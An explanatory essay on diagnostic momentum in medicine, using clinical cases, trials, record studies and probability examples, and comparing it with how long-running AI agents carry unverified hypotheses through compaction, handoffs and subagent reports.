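# Diagnostic momentum in medicine and what it teaches about errors in long-running AI agents

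## What is diagnostic momentum, and why compare it with the errors of AI agents?

Diagnostic momentum occurs when people come to accept a provisional diagnosis as it passes between them, without evidence to justify the added certainty. Suppose a doctor in an emergency department suspects heart failure on the first evening. By the third day, several colleagues have repeated the diagnosis, the notes no longer record any doubt, and nobody has seen the result of the test that could confirm it or rule it out. Patient safety researchers consider this one cause of diagnostic error. Most of the remedies they propose focus on the handoff (the transfer of a case, with its notes and responsibility, to another clinician) or on getting clinicians to reconsider the diagnosis.

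A newer reason to study diagnostic momentum is the rise of AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks in many steps. They too carry early guesses forward in notes and summaries. If those guesses come to be treated as fact, as they do in hospitals, the people who build agents could learn from two decades of medical work on the problem, including its failures.

The standard definition comes from *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them* (2003), by the emergency physician Pat Croskerry. He called the biases and failed mental shortcuts that mislead doctors "cognitive dispositions to respond". In the version of his list in Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, the entry for "diagnosis momentum" describes labels that grow "stickier and stickier" once attached to a patient. Paramedics, nurses, physicians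 or the patients themselves pass the label along until what began as a possibility is treated as definite and the alternatives are no longer considered.

A doctor working alone can commit any of the four errors that people most easily confuse with diagnostic momentum. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information, so that the doctor fixes on a striking feature of the case and fails to adjust when later findings come in. In confirmation bias, the doctor looks for findings that support the diagnosis and neglects those that could refute it, even though the latter are often more decisive. Premature closure means ending the search before adequately testing the leading explanation. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes it as taking a working diagnosis, the one a clinician acts on for now, for a final one. Framing occurs when the way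 someone presents a problem influences the doctor's judgment, as when a doctor judges a risk differently depending on whether the figures describe survival or death.

Framing is the hardest of these to distinguish from momentum, because every handoff frames the case for the person who receives it. But a single framing can sway one reader, whereas momentum requires certainty to build up over a sequence of people. One way to tell them apart in practice is to record, at each handoff, how confident the diagnosis sounded and what new evidence had arrived since the previous one. If confidence rises without new evidence, the pattern is momentum. The other biases may well contribute to it at each handoff, and Croskerry warns that the entries on his list overlap considerably.

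Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs* (Frye, Adewale and colleagues, 2018) treats it as another name for the bandwagon effect, so the term covers even a single clinician who trusts an old label. Croskerry's wording is more useful because it emphasizes the transfer between people, which a hospital can redesign.

### A case from first label to late correction

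*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) presents a teaching case in enough detail to trace the heart failure diagnosis from one clinician to the next. The patient came to an emergency department with a cough and two months of increasing breathlessness. She spoke only Spanish, and her son gave the history without an interpreter. He had noticed that she was losing weight but did not know how her rheumatoid arthritis had been treated, and most of her records were in another health system. The examining doctor heard crackles throughout her lungs but found no swelling in her legs. Her pro-BNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, was high, and a radiology resident's preliminary reading of her chest X-ray was congested blood vessels in the lungs.

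Heart failure was a reasonable guess. The emergency resident ordered furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, and handed the patient over to the night resident as a woman with hypertension, diabetes and heart failure who was having an "exacerbation". That description presented heart failure as an old condition that had flared up, although nobody had confirmed that the patient had ever had it. It also left out her rheumatoid arthritis.

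The night resident had six other admissions. By then the emergency resident's shift had ended and the son had gone home, so there was nobody to ask. After a quick examination, the night resident handed the patient to the day team and mentioned that a language barrier had limited the history. The problem list gave heart failure without a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. It also listed the pro-BNP and the X-ray as confirming heart failure as the likely cause. Mull and colleagues locate the diagnostic momentum here, because the two findings that had prompted the original guess now served as confirmation of it, without any new test.

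Hours later, the day resident presented this history to the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. They ordered an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart) and the patient's usual medicines, although nobody yet had a complete list of them. The echocardiogram could have tested the diagnosis directly, but it was lost in a cardiologist's reading queue until the fourth day.

On the third day, two junior residents read the senior radiologist's report on the X-ray. It agreed with the first reading but also described faint, scattered opacities, which nobody had flagged. The residents suggested lung disease. The attending physician replied that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, and the residents did not raise the idea again. That night the patient's oxygen level fell. The nurses called in another team, which added an antibiotic, an inhaler and a corticosteroid, which dampens the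 immune response.

The correction came on day four, mostly from information that had existed all along. Her old medication lists arrived and showed that for three to four months she had been taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system and so raises the risk of tuberculosis. The echocardiogram showed that her heart pumped normally, and a CT scan showed innumerable tiny nodules in her lungs. The doctors now wrote a proper differential diagnosis that included miliary tuberculosis, a form of the disease that spreads through the body and produces tiny lesions. Her breathing failed during a further procedure, after which a culture supported that diagnosis. She died two weeks later, and an autopsy found miliary tuberculosis.

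The case does not prove that the label killed her. Doctors also found a large clot in the arteries of her lungs, and on the first day a default setting in the ordering system had led the resident to enter the wrong form of the drug meant to prevent clots. The missing interpreter and the lost echocardiogram were organisational failures as much as errors in thinking. Mull and colleagues also already knew the outcome when they identified seven biases in the case. Still, the case clearly shows the mechanism, in which a possible new condition became an established one, its supporting evidence was counted again as proof, and the one fact that pointed to a different explanation was lost at the first handoff.

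Frye and colleagues report a less one-sided case. A 23-year-old woman had come to emergency departments with repeated headaches, which doctors had labelled migraine. At a shift change, the outgoing doctor described her as a migraine patient who could go home once she improved. The incoming doctor found her drowsy and at first attributed this to the medication, but ordered a scan when the drowsiness persisted. She had a sinus infection that had eroded through bone towards the brain. The earlier doctors had some real evidence for migraine beyond each other's diagnoses, since a CT and an MRI of her head had both been normal. A fair account of diagnostic momentum has to exclude the confidence that this evidence justified.

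Nobody knows what share of diagnostic errors momentum causes, and even the overall rate of diagnostic error is uncertain. In *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, Yen, Epling and colleagues (2026) estimate that errors affect about 5% of patients in US outpatient care, while Mull and colleagues cite an older estimate of 10% to 20% for diagnosis in general. These figures measure different things, and *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* attributes the spread among such estimates to differing definitions and methods. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised simulator trial of what happens when doctors inherit a mistaken diagnosis, also starts from 5% but notes that prospective studies suggest a higher rate. Momentum is harder to count than diagnostic error as a whole because a reviewer needs to know how sure each person was at each transfer. Yen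 and colleagues observe that medical records capture test results well but capture cognitive bias and team communication badly.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as searches or edits and reading their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the action, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns an answer.

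At each call, the model sees only the text it receives, called the context, which includes its own earlier work. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, word for word. If the model wrote at step five that a database probably caused a fault, that sentence is still in the input at step fifty, alongside the logs it was based on.

A model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in one call, and its accuracy tends to fall as the context fills up. Engineers therefore use compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise its own history. The summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and discards redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most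 recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". The missing rheumatoid arthritis was such a detail. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two ways developers can get some control over what is lost. They can keep the latest turns verbatim, or write their own instructions for the summary when the default one omits something that a later step needs.

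Agents also have handoffs in a more literal sense. A developer can clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with a written account of the state of the work and the next steps. An Anthropic engineering post on long-running applications contrasts this with compaction, which preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The fresh agent depends on how much the handoff document contains. *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A lead agent can also delegate part of a task to a subagent with its own context. The subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and then return a report of one or two thousand. The lead agent sees the evidence behind the report only if it looks for it.

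### The comparison as a hypothesis

Suppose an agent has to find out why a company's nightly report fails. An early log contains a timeout, and the agent writes that the database is probably too slow. Forty steps later, compaction produces a summary with the line "Cause: slow database. Next: raise the time limit." The summary omits the word "probably" and a second log entry that did not fit this explanation. The agent then continues from the summary. Comparing this example with the case of the elderly woman suggests three parallels.

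| In the hospital | In the agent | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic label | Hypothesis in the agent's own text | The model gives a written guess more weight than the evidence for it deserves |
| Chart and problem list | Context and saved notes | Later steps build on recorded conclusions and seldom return to the raw findings |
| Shift change | Compaction, a fresh start or a subagent's report | Summaries keep the conclusion and lose the doubts |

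Each assumption could be false. An agent whose whole history still fits in its context is better placed than the night resident, because it can reread the original log, while the resident could not reach the person who had taken the history. Compaction also differs from a shift change, since the same model writes the summary and then uses it, like a doctor returning to their own notes after a night's sleep. Delegation is closer to a hospital handoff, because the lead agent receives a conclusion that another agent reached.

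There is also a risk of calling every stubborn error momentum. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes premature commitment, in which agents settle on one reading of the evidence early and spend the rest of the run defending it. This can happen within a single unbroken run, so its medical relatives are anchoring and premature closure. If an error is momentum in the strict sense, the hypothesis should also look more certain after a summary or handoff than it did before, so evidence of either failure does not count as evidence of the other.

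A user can rerun an agent from a clean state, but a hospital cannot return a patient to the first evening and have a second team start without knowing the earlier diagnosis. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) explains that Codex stores its conversations so that a user can resume one, roll it back, or fork it into a separate branch. A user can therefore run the same task with and without the inherited hypothesis and compare the results. However, the agent may have changed files or other systems in the meantime, and rolling back the conversation does not by itself undo those changes.

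The other difference puts the agent at a disadvantage. Copies of one model may share its mistakes, so a fresh copy with an empty context can reach the same wrong answer on its own. Most of the evidence comes from different models, whose errors should be less alike than those of copies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in one set of benchmark results, at least about double the rate expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and it reached 97% for one pair of closely related Llama models. Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

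These are tests with fixed answers, and agents on long tasks may behave differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues that agents should be compared by their whole configuration, including instructions, memory, tools and history, so two copies of a model with different contexts could be more independent than their shared origin suggests. But a clean restart removes only the inherited text. If the model itself tends towards the wrong explanation, five fresh runs that agree may be little better evidence than one. Doctors who trained from the same textbooks share errors too.

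## How strongly does an earlier diagnosis sway the next clinician?

Nobody knows what the elderly woman's doctors would have concluded without the heart failure label, so her case cannot show how strongly it influenced them. Measuring that influence requires comparing clinicians who inherit a diagnosis with clinicians who assess the same kind of patient without one. Researchers have made this comparison in a simulator, in hospital records and with written cases, and their results conflict.

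### A heart attack introduced as a lung clot

The largest effect comes from *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial that Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues ran in Basel. Each participant played the resident on call in an emergency department and spent a few minutes with a patient, a mannequin voiced by an experienced doctor. The patient was a 49-year-old accountant who had chest pain and shortness of breath because he was having a heart attack. After his opening statement, he only answered questions. If asked, he described a pressing pain behind the breastbone that spread to his left elbow and neck, which is typical of a heart attack.

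The researchers randomly assigned 156 fourth-year medical students to three versions of that statement, 52 to each. In every version, the patient said his family doctor had sent him in urgently. The doctor had called it a medical emergency in one version, a heart attack in another and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) in the third. After four minutes, a senior doctor came in and asked for the likely diagnosis. Students who had heard about an embolism got a fifth minute to check the claim.

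Of the students given no prior diagnosis, 92% identified the heart attack, compared with 94% of those given the correct diagnosis and 27% of those given the wrong one. In the last group, 60% answered embolism, compared with 2% in each of the others. The scoring was generous, since a student who mentioned a heart attack as one possibility counted as correct. The paper's text gives 14 correct students in the misled group, but one table lists 21 (still only 40%), apparently because the table includes everyone who did not answer embolism.

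The team then ran the no-diagnosis and wrong-diagnosis versions with 44 physicians, who typically had eight to ten years of experience. Of those given no diagnosis, 95% (20 of 21) were correct, compared with 65% (15 of 23) of those given the wrong one. Six of those 23 answered embolism (26%, misprinted as 19% in the abstract). The researchers had planned for about 80 physicians but stopped halfway, when a scheduled interim analysis showed a clear difference in diagnoses. Trials stopped early because of a striking result tend to overestimate the effect, and a rough 95% confidence interval for this 30-point difference runs from about 9 to 52 points. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the effect exists in physicians than of its size.

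Routine testing seems to have protected the physicians' patient even when the label misled them. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, would probably have revealed the heart attack, so the researchers also counted everyone who either named the right diagnosis or ordered an ECG. By this measure, 91% of the physicians given the misleading label succeeded, compared with 100% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Six of the eight physicians with a wrong diagnosis had ordered an ECG. Among students, the success rate was 98% without the misleading label and 54% with it.

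The misled students asked as many questions as those without a label, a median of seven, although they had an extra minute. But they rarely tested the family doctor's diagnosis. The median student asked one question specific to embolism, such as whether a leg was swollen or the patient had coughed up blood, and the median physician asked three. The patient's answers to all such questions counted against embolism. Participants who reached the correct diagnosis did not ask significantly more of these questions than those who did not. The students who diagnosed the heart attack were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like and where it spread. Many students had listed these as typical features of a heart attack in a questionnaire beforehand, but they were no more likely to ask about them than students who had not.

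Students given the correct label asked a median of five questions, two fewer than students without a label, and checked less for chest pain symptoms and heart disease risk factors. They were right 94% of the time because the family doctor was right. The trial could not show much benefit from a correct label, because 92% of students without a label also solved the case.

The label also affected the students' choice of tests and treatment. In the misled group, 42% requested a D-dimer test, which looks for signs of clotting, compared with none of the students without a label. Only one of the 52 misled students gave aspirin, a standard early treatment for a heart attack, compared with nine in the group without a label. A colleague who took over would have seen tests for a clot in the chart, which might have made embolism look better supported than it was.

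Meyer and colleagues tested only one disease and one false label, at a single centre. They chose two conditions that doctors often confuse in real cases, so the result may not apply to diagnoses that are easier to tell apart.

### Triage notes in veterans' hospitals

Giving real patients a false diagnosis for an experiment would be unethical, so evidence from working hospitals has to come from labels that staff write during routine care. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) analysed 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients who were already diagnosed with heart failure and came in short of breath. Before a doctor saw them, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, based on what the patient reported. This note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. Ly and colleagues tested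 whether the mention made doctors less likely to look for a lung clot, which can also cause breathlessness.

After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of visits where it didn't. When they did test, they did so 15.5 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. They also ordered more BNP tests for heart strain in those visits (78.0% against 71.1%). During the visit, they diagnosed clots in 0.08% of patients whose note mentioned heart failure and 0.23% of the others. But within 30 days, the proportions with a diagnosed clot were about the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%.

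Ly and colleagues found that, at 30 days, labelled patients were about as likely as the others to have been diagnosed with a clot, with no detectable difference between the groups. If heart failure really was the better explanation for the labelled patients' breathlessness, doctors were right to test them less, and fewer of them should have had clots. The researchers infer that the clots were present at the first visit and that doctors found them later when the note mentioned heart failure. We would expect this pattern from anchoring.

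This result does not prove anchoring, partly because the nurses did not assign the label at random. Patients who received it had more severe and longer-standing heart failure. They were also less likely to have had a recent cancer diagnosis, a previous clot or a fast heartbeat, all of which make a clot more likely. The researchers adjusted for these factors, compared visits to the same physician and found similar results in a smaller matched sample. But the records did not include everything the doctors could see, such as swelling in both legs, which might have pointed to heart failure.

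The key counts are also small. Among the roughly 4,400 visits with the label, the unadjusted rate of clots found during the visit amounts to about two patients, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the other group's rate. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more, so the labelled patients' true risk could have been about a fifth lower, which might justify part of the one-third drop in testing. The 30-day count could also include clots that formed after the visit, for example during a hospital stay.

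The note may also have had no effect. A patient who thinks their heart failure has flared up may tell the nurse and then repeat it to the doctor. The note would then record the patient's opinion, and the doctor would be responding to the patient. Ly and colleagues call this patient cueing and cannot rule it out. Some independent support comes from a recent experiment, discussed by Martínez and Martínez (2026) in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced physicians' decisions. Even if a hospital removed diagnoses from its triage notes, the patient's own account could still sway the doctor.

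Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone. The label in their study was also much less misleading than the one in Basel, because these patients really did have heart failure. The error was to focus on that known condition and overlook a new one.

### Why did referral letters leave accuracy unchanged?

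In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) expected a result like the one in Basel but did not find it. They analysed the answers of 39 medical interns who each read six fictional letters from a general practitioner to an emergency department. Two of the letters gave only the main complaint, two suggested the correct diagnosis and two suggested a plausible wrong one. In one case, the patient had a twisted ovary and the misleading letter suggested appendicitis. The researchers varied which cases appeared with which kind of letter.

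On a scale where 1 is fully correct, average accuracy was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences were not statistically significant. Confidence did not change significantly either, staying between 6.2 and 6.4 out of 10. But the interns considered fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis, listing an average of 1.52 with a correct suggestion and 1.42 with a wrong one, compared with 1.85 without a suggestion. The researchers asked for these lists only after the interns had diagnosed all six cases, so that making them would not prompt the interns to reconsider their answers.

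The small sample alone doesn't explain the conflict with Basel. A study of 39 people could easily miss a modest effect, but accuracy was slightly higher with a wrong suggestion than with none. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, based on the published averages, runs from a 10-point fall to a 20-point rise, which excludes a drop as large as the 30 points among the Basel physicians. Recruitment may have affected who took part, since only 44 of the 97 people who opened the online survey completed it, but nearly all the others left before seeing a case.

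The difficulty of the cases explains part of the result. A wrong suggestion can only mislead someone who would otherwise have been right, and without a suggestion the interns were right less than half the time. Only 2 of 12 recognised the twisted ovary without one, so suggesting appendicitis could hardly reduce the number of correct answers. But difficulty does not explain the results in the easier cases. All 12 interns who read the heart failure case without a suggestion got it right, and so did 10 of the 11 whose letter suggested pneumonia. In the gallstone case, 8 of 11 were right without a suggestion and 9 of 12 were right when the letter suggested a kidney stone. These groups are tiny, but neither case shows a large drop in accuracy like the one in Basel.

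In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) found that wrong suggestions swayed residents even in written cases, so such cases are not necessarily too artificial to produce the effect. They gave 38 residents 75 seconds to read each of eight cases and say whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis. The residents accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. The reported scores imply that they also accepted about 41% of the wrong ones, although the paper's text gives 52%. In a pilot study without suggestions, similar participants had correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that carried wrong suggestions in the main study, so many of the residents probably knew enough to reject them. Seeing four correct suggestions first did not make the residents more likely to accept the wrong ones that followed.

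Written cases, however, remove the need to search for information. Staal's interns were given the relevant findings, including those that did not fit the suggestion. The Basel participants learned only what they thought to ask about, so a false label could mislead them by affecting which questions they asked as well as how they interpreted the answers.

Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperience may have protected their interns. Experienced doctors often recognise a disease by its resemblance to earlier cases, while beginners have to reason more deliberately and so may notice when a finding does not fit. The Basel results count against this explanation because students there were misled far more often than physicians.

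Time pressure is a more plausible reason for the difference. Staal's interns had no time limit and spent about two minutes on each case. Van den Berge's residents had 75 seconds, and the Basel participants had five minutes to question, examine and diagnose a patient. Martínez and Martínez argue that written cases may understate bias because they lack the interruptions, fatigue and competing patients of a real clinic. But they add that real clinics offer help, such as a colleague's advice, that written cases do not.

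However, a suggestion can bias people even when they have plenty of time. In two laboratory experiments modelled on medical diagnosis, Hannah and Brooks asked participants to judge how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category before they classified it. This biased them substantially towards the suggestion, even though they had explicit rules, unambiguous items and no need to hurry. Like van den Berge's residents, these participants had to evaluate the suggestion, whereas Staal's interns could ignore it. Having to evaluate a suggestion may therefore matter as much as time pressure, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

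### How often is the inherited diagnosis wrong?

The risk of trusting a colleague's diagnosis depends on how often the colleague is wrong. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, the final diagnosis differed from the emergency diagnosis in 10.1% of 515 patients who moved from a Swiss emergency department to an internal medicine ward. Hautz, Kündig and colleagues (2021) give a similar figure, 12.3% of 755 patients who made the same kind of move, in *Automated identification of diagnostic labelling errors in medicine*. The emergency diagnosis therefore usually matches the final one, and a ward doctor who doubted every label would waste a lot of time.

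These figures could overestimate or underestimate error. As Hautz and colleagues point out, a diagnosis can change because the disease has developed or a complication has appeared. But if the ward keeps a wrong diagnosis, the two records agree and the error goes uncounted, so diagnostic momentum would make emergency diagnoses look more accurate than they are.

Suppose that 10% of inherited diagnoses are wrong and that each wrong one lowers the next doctor's accuracy by 30 percentage points, as it did for the Basel physicians. That would add about three wrong diagnoses per hundred patients, before subtracting any errors that correct inherited diagnoses prevent. This estimate is rough because it applies the result of one simulated emergency to every kind of case. But it shows how a large experimental effect could produce a modest number of errors in practice, though three patients in a hundred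 would still be a serious problem in a busy hospital.

### Repeated misses in radiology

Radiology is useful for studying repeated errors because hospitals keep the images, so a later reader can check what an earlier one missed. In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed delayed diagnoses and found that errors often persisted across several examinations. In 196 (30%) of 656 examinations with a delayed diagnosis, radiologists missed the finding again on a later examination, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, a news report on an earlier presentation of their data.

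That does not mean that 30% of the errors were inherited, because two radiologists may both miss a small, faint tumour even if the second never reads the first one's report. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces Kim and Mansfield's classification of the causes, which suggests a much smaller role for earlier reports. The classification covers 1,269 errors that a US Army medical centre reviewed at problem-case conferences over eight years. Only 6% fell under "satisfaction of report", which means relying uncritically on the previous report and so repeating its error. In 42% of the errors, the radiologist failed to report a visible abnormality, and in another 22% the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. Failure to consult earlier images accounted for 5%, almost as many as trusting an old report too much. These cases came from conferences about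 errors, so the percentages do not show how often either problem occurs in everyday work.

*Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* (Lange, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) compared the reports on sequences of bone scans with the results of 216 biopsies, a more reliable way to tell which reports were right. When an initial MRI had missed a cancer, every CT scan that followed missed it too, compared with only 30% when the initial examination was an X-ray. Lange and colleagues suggest that radiologists may defer more to an earlier scan if it comes from a more accurate technique.

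A simpler explanation is that cancers missed on MRI were probably hard to see on CT as well, since MRI detected 92% of the cancers in this study and CT only 74%. The groups were also very small, and the overall accuracy of each technique did not differ significantly based on whether another kind of scan had come first.

An older experiment avoids the problem of hard cases by pairing the same difficult images with different information. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, showed expert and novice radiologists chest films from patients who were either healthy or had bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways, along with fictitious patient histories that suggested one or the other. The histories changed both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported seeing. A mistaken expectation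 can thus affect the findings that doctors record, and a colleague who later reads those findings may take them as independent support for the diagnosis.

### Judging an error after the outcome is known

The 6% figure for satisfaction of report also depends on how well reviewers can tell why a radiologist made a mistake. Reviewers at a problem-case conference know that the diagnosis was wrong, which can change what they see in the case. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it.

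*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a case's outcome affects how many cognitive biases physicians find in it. Thirty-seven physicians read eight cases and chose the biases in each from a list. The outcome implied that the original diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also did not agree on which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0 and 0.044, where 1 would usually mean perfect agreement.

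Hindsight affects judgments about images too. Brady cites a 1993 study in which radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they didn't know about the later diagnosis, and in 75% when they did. A reviewer who knows about the diagnosis might conclude that the first radiologist was careless, although many competent radiologists would have missed the same signs.

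These results cast doubt on much of the evidence doctors use to illustrate diagnostic momentum, including the list of biases in the elderly woman's case. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites a study of patients who had to be moved to intensive care within 48 hours of admission. That study named anchoring as the most prominent bias in cases where the diagnoses did not match. Such studies may be right about individual cases, but if reviewers cannot agree on which bias is present, they cannot reliably count how often each one causes harm.

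Norman (2016), a review of the causes of errors in clinical reasoning, concludes that experiments can induce cognitive biases but that the contribution of these biases to real diagnostic errors is not well established. It emphasises gaps in knowledge as a competing explanation. Gaps in knowledge cannot explain the main result in Basel, because random assignment produced similar groups and nearly everyone without the false label solved the case. Ordinary hospital errors rarely have a comparison group that could separate the two explanations. Trials and record studies like those of Meyer and Ly are therefore stronger evidence than lists of biases from case reviews, even though they cover fewer situations.

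### From one transfer to several

Evidence from single transfers shows that a wrong diagnosis can mislead the next clinician, even one with years of experience. The typical size of this effect is unclear, since it was large in the Basel simulation and undetectable in Staal's referral letters. The hospital data are consistent with a smaller effect on testing, but the label there was not randomly assigned, and it was not false. A suggested diagnosis can also lead clinicians to consider fewer alternatives without changing their final answer. This may matter later if the patient's condition changes and nobody has kept another explanation in mind.

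Evidence on chains of transfers is much weaker, although such chains are common. In *Hospital ward transitions and outcomes in critical care survivors*, 5,335 of 12,836 patients (42%) had four or more ward transitions during their hospital stay. None of the experiments described above followed a case from one clinician to a second and then a third. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a narrative review of handover failures and diagnostic momentum that covers publications up to April 2026, draws on interviews, observational studies, professional standards and other sources.

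These studies also provide little evidence about growing certainty. The Basel researchers recorded the participants' diagnoses but not how sure they were. Staal and colleagues did measure confidence, and a suggested diagnosis did not raise it. Confidence could still play an important part in a chain. In the first experiment in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 194 family physicians made an initial diagnosis and then received more information about the patient. Each extra point of initial certainty on a ten-point scale was associated with about 20% lower odds of changing the diagnosis. But these doctors had made the first diagnosis themselves, so the result does not show how a colleague's certainty would affect them.

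Researchers could study this directly by passing each participant's actual notes to the next and tracking confidence and new evidence along the chain. A comparison group would assess the same patient at each stage without the inherited diagnosis. Multiplying the effect of one transfer by the number of transfers would not give the effect of the whole chain, because people pass on corrections as well as errors. In Basel, 15 of the 23 physicians who heard the false diagnosis still recognised the heart attack, and a colleague taking over from any of them could have inherited the correct diagnosis.

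## Why can a guess look more certain after it has been passed on?

A clinician who takes over a patient usually has good reason to trust the existing diagnosis, which held up about nine times in ten in the Swiss studies described above. The first doctor may also have learned things that the next doctor can't, such as how the patient was breathing before treatment or what a relative said before going home. Ignoring the diagnosis would throw that information away, so becoming more confident after hearing a careful colleague's opinion isn't in itself a bias.

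Momentum is the part of the added confidence that no new evidence supports. To separate it from justified deference, we need to work out how much confidence the evidence supports. The numbers in the next three examples are invented for illustration.

### How a missing doubt changes the diagnosis

Suppose a doctor examines a breathless patient and puts the chance of heart failure at 70% and the chance of a lung clot at 30%, so the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of heart failure. Overnight, a new finding arrives that is five times as probable if the patient has a clot as it is if the patient has heart failure (a likelihood ratio of 5 for the clot). The doctor updates the odds by multiplying the clot's side by 5, which gives 7 to 15. The chance of heart failure has fallen to 7 in 22, or about 32%, and a clot is now the more likely explanation.

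Now suppose the first doctor wrote only "heart failure", and the next doctor took this to mean 95% certainty. The odds start at 19 to 1, and the same finding changes them to 19 to 5, which leaves heart failure at 79%. The second doctor has given the finding its full weight but will probably go on treating heart failure. After the handoff, a finding needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to make the clot more likely than heart failure, whereas with the original odds it needed one above about 2.3.

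The second doctor's reading might be sensible if colleagues wrote a diagnosis without a qualifier only when they were nearly sure. The error arises when the reader understands something different from what the writer meant. Such misunderstandings can also exaggerate a doubt. *Position* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that assess applications, describes hedged phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" that later agents treated as signs of hidden risk. Those agents denied applications 23% more often than when the same data was worded neutrally.

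### Counting the same evidence twice

Confidence can also grow when the note is accurate. Suppose heart failure and a clot seemed equally likely before triage, and the triage findings moved the odds to 7 to 3 in favor of heart failure. The second clinician hears that heart failure is the probable diagnosis, then reads the triage findings and counts them again as evidence for it. Multiplying 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, so the probability rises from 70% to 84% although nobody has learned anything new. The elderly woman's problem list made this mistake easy because it cited the original findings as confirmation.

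If the second clinician had run a separate test that favoured heart failure by the same amount, 84% would have been correct. So we can't recognise momentum from the confidence level alone, and have to know where each piece of evidence came from.

In Eyster and Rabin's model (*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, 2010), each person sees all the earlier opinions and treats every one as an independent judgement, even though the later opinions already include the earlier ones. The third person therefore counts the first person's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the number doubles with each further person.

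Suppose only the first clinician in our example has any evidence, and the second adopts the 70% estimate. The third sees two colleagues at 70%, treats their estimates as independent and reaches 84%. The fourth combines 70%, 70% and 84% in the same way and reaches 97%, even though all the evidence comes from one triage assessment. New evidence does not always correct this kind of error. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, everyone received a new clue and revealed exactly how confident they were, yet 11% of the groups became fully confident in the wrong answer.

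### How long can an error survive?

Suppose that each of four handoffs has a 30% chance of correcting a wrong diagnosis. The error survives all four with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, so repeated handoffs would remove most errors. But each clinician who accepts the diagnosis might make the next one less inclined to question it, for example because doctors order fewer tests for other conditions once a patient has a diagnosis. If the chance of correction halves at each handoff, from 30% to 15%, 7.5% and 3.75%, then 53% of errors survive. Most of the correction happens at the first two handoffs, after which 60% of errors remain.

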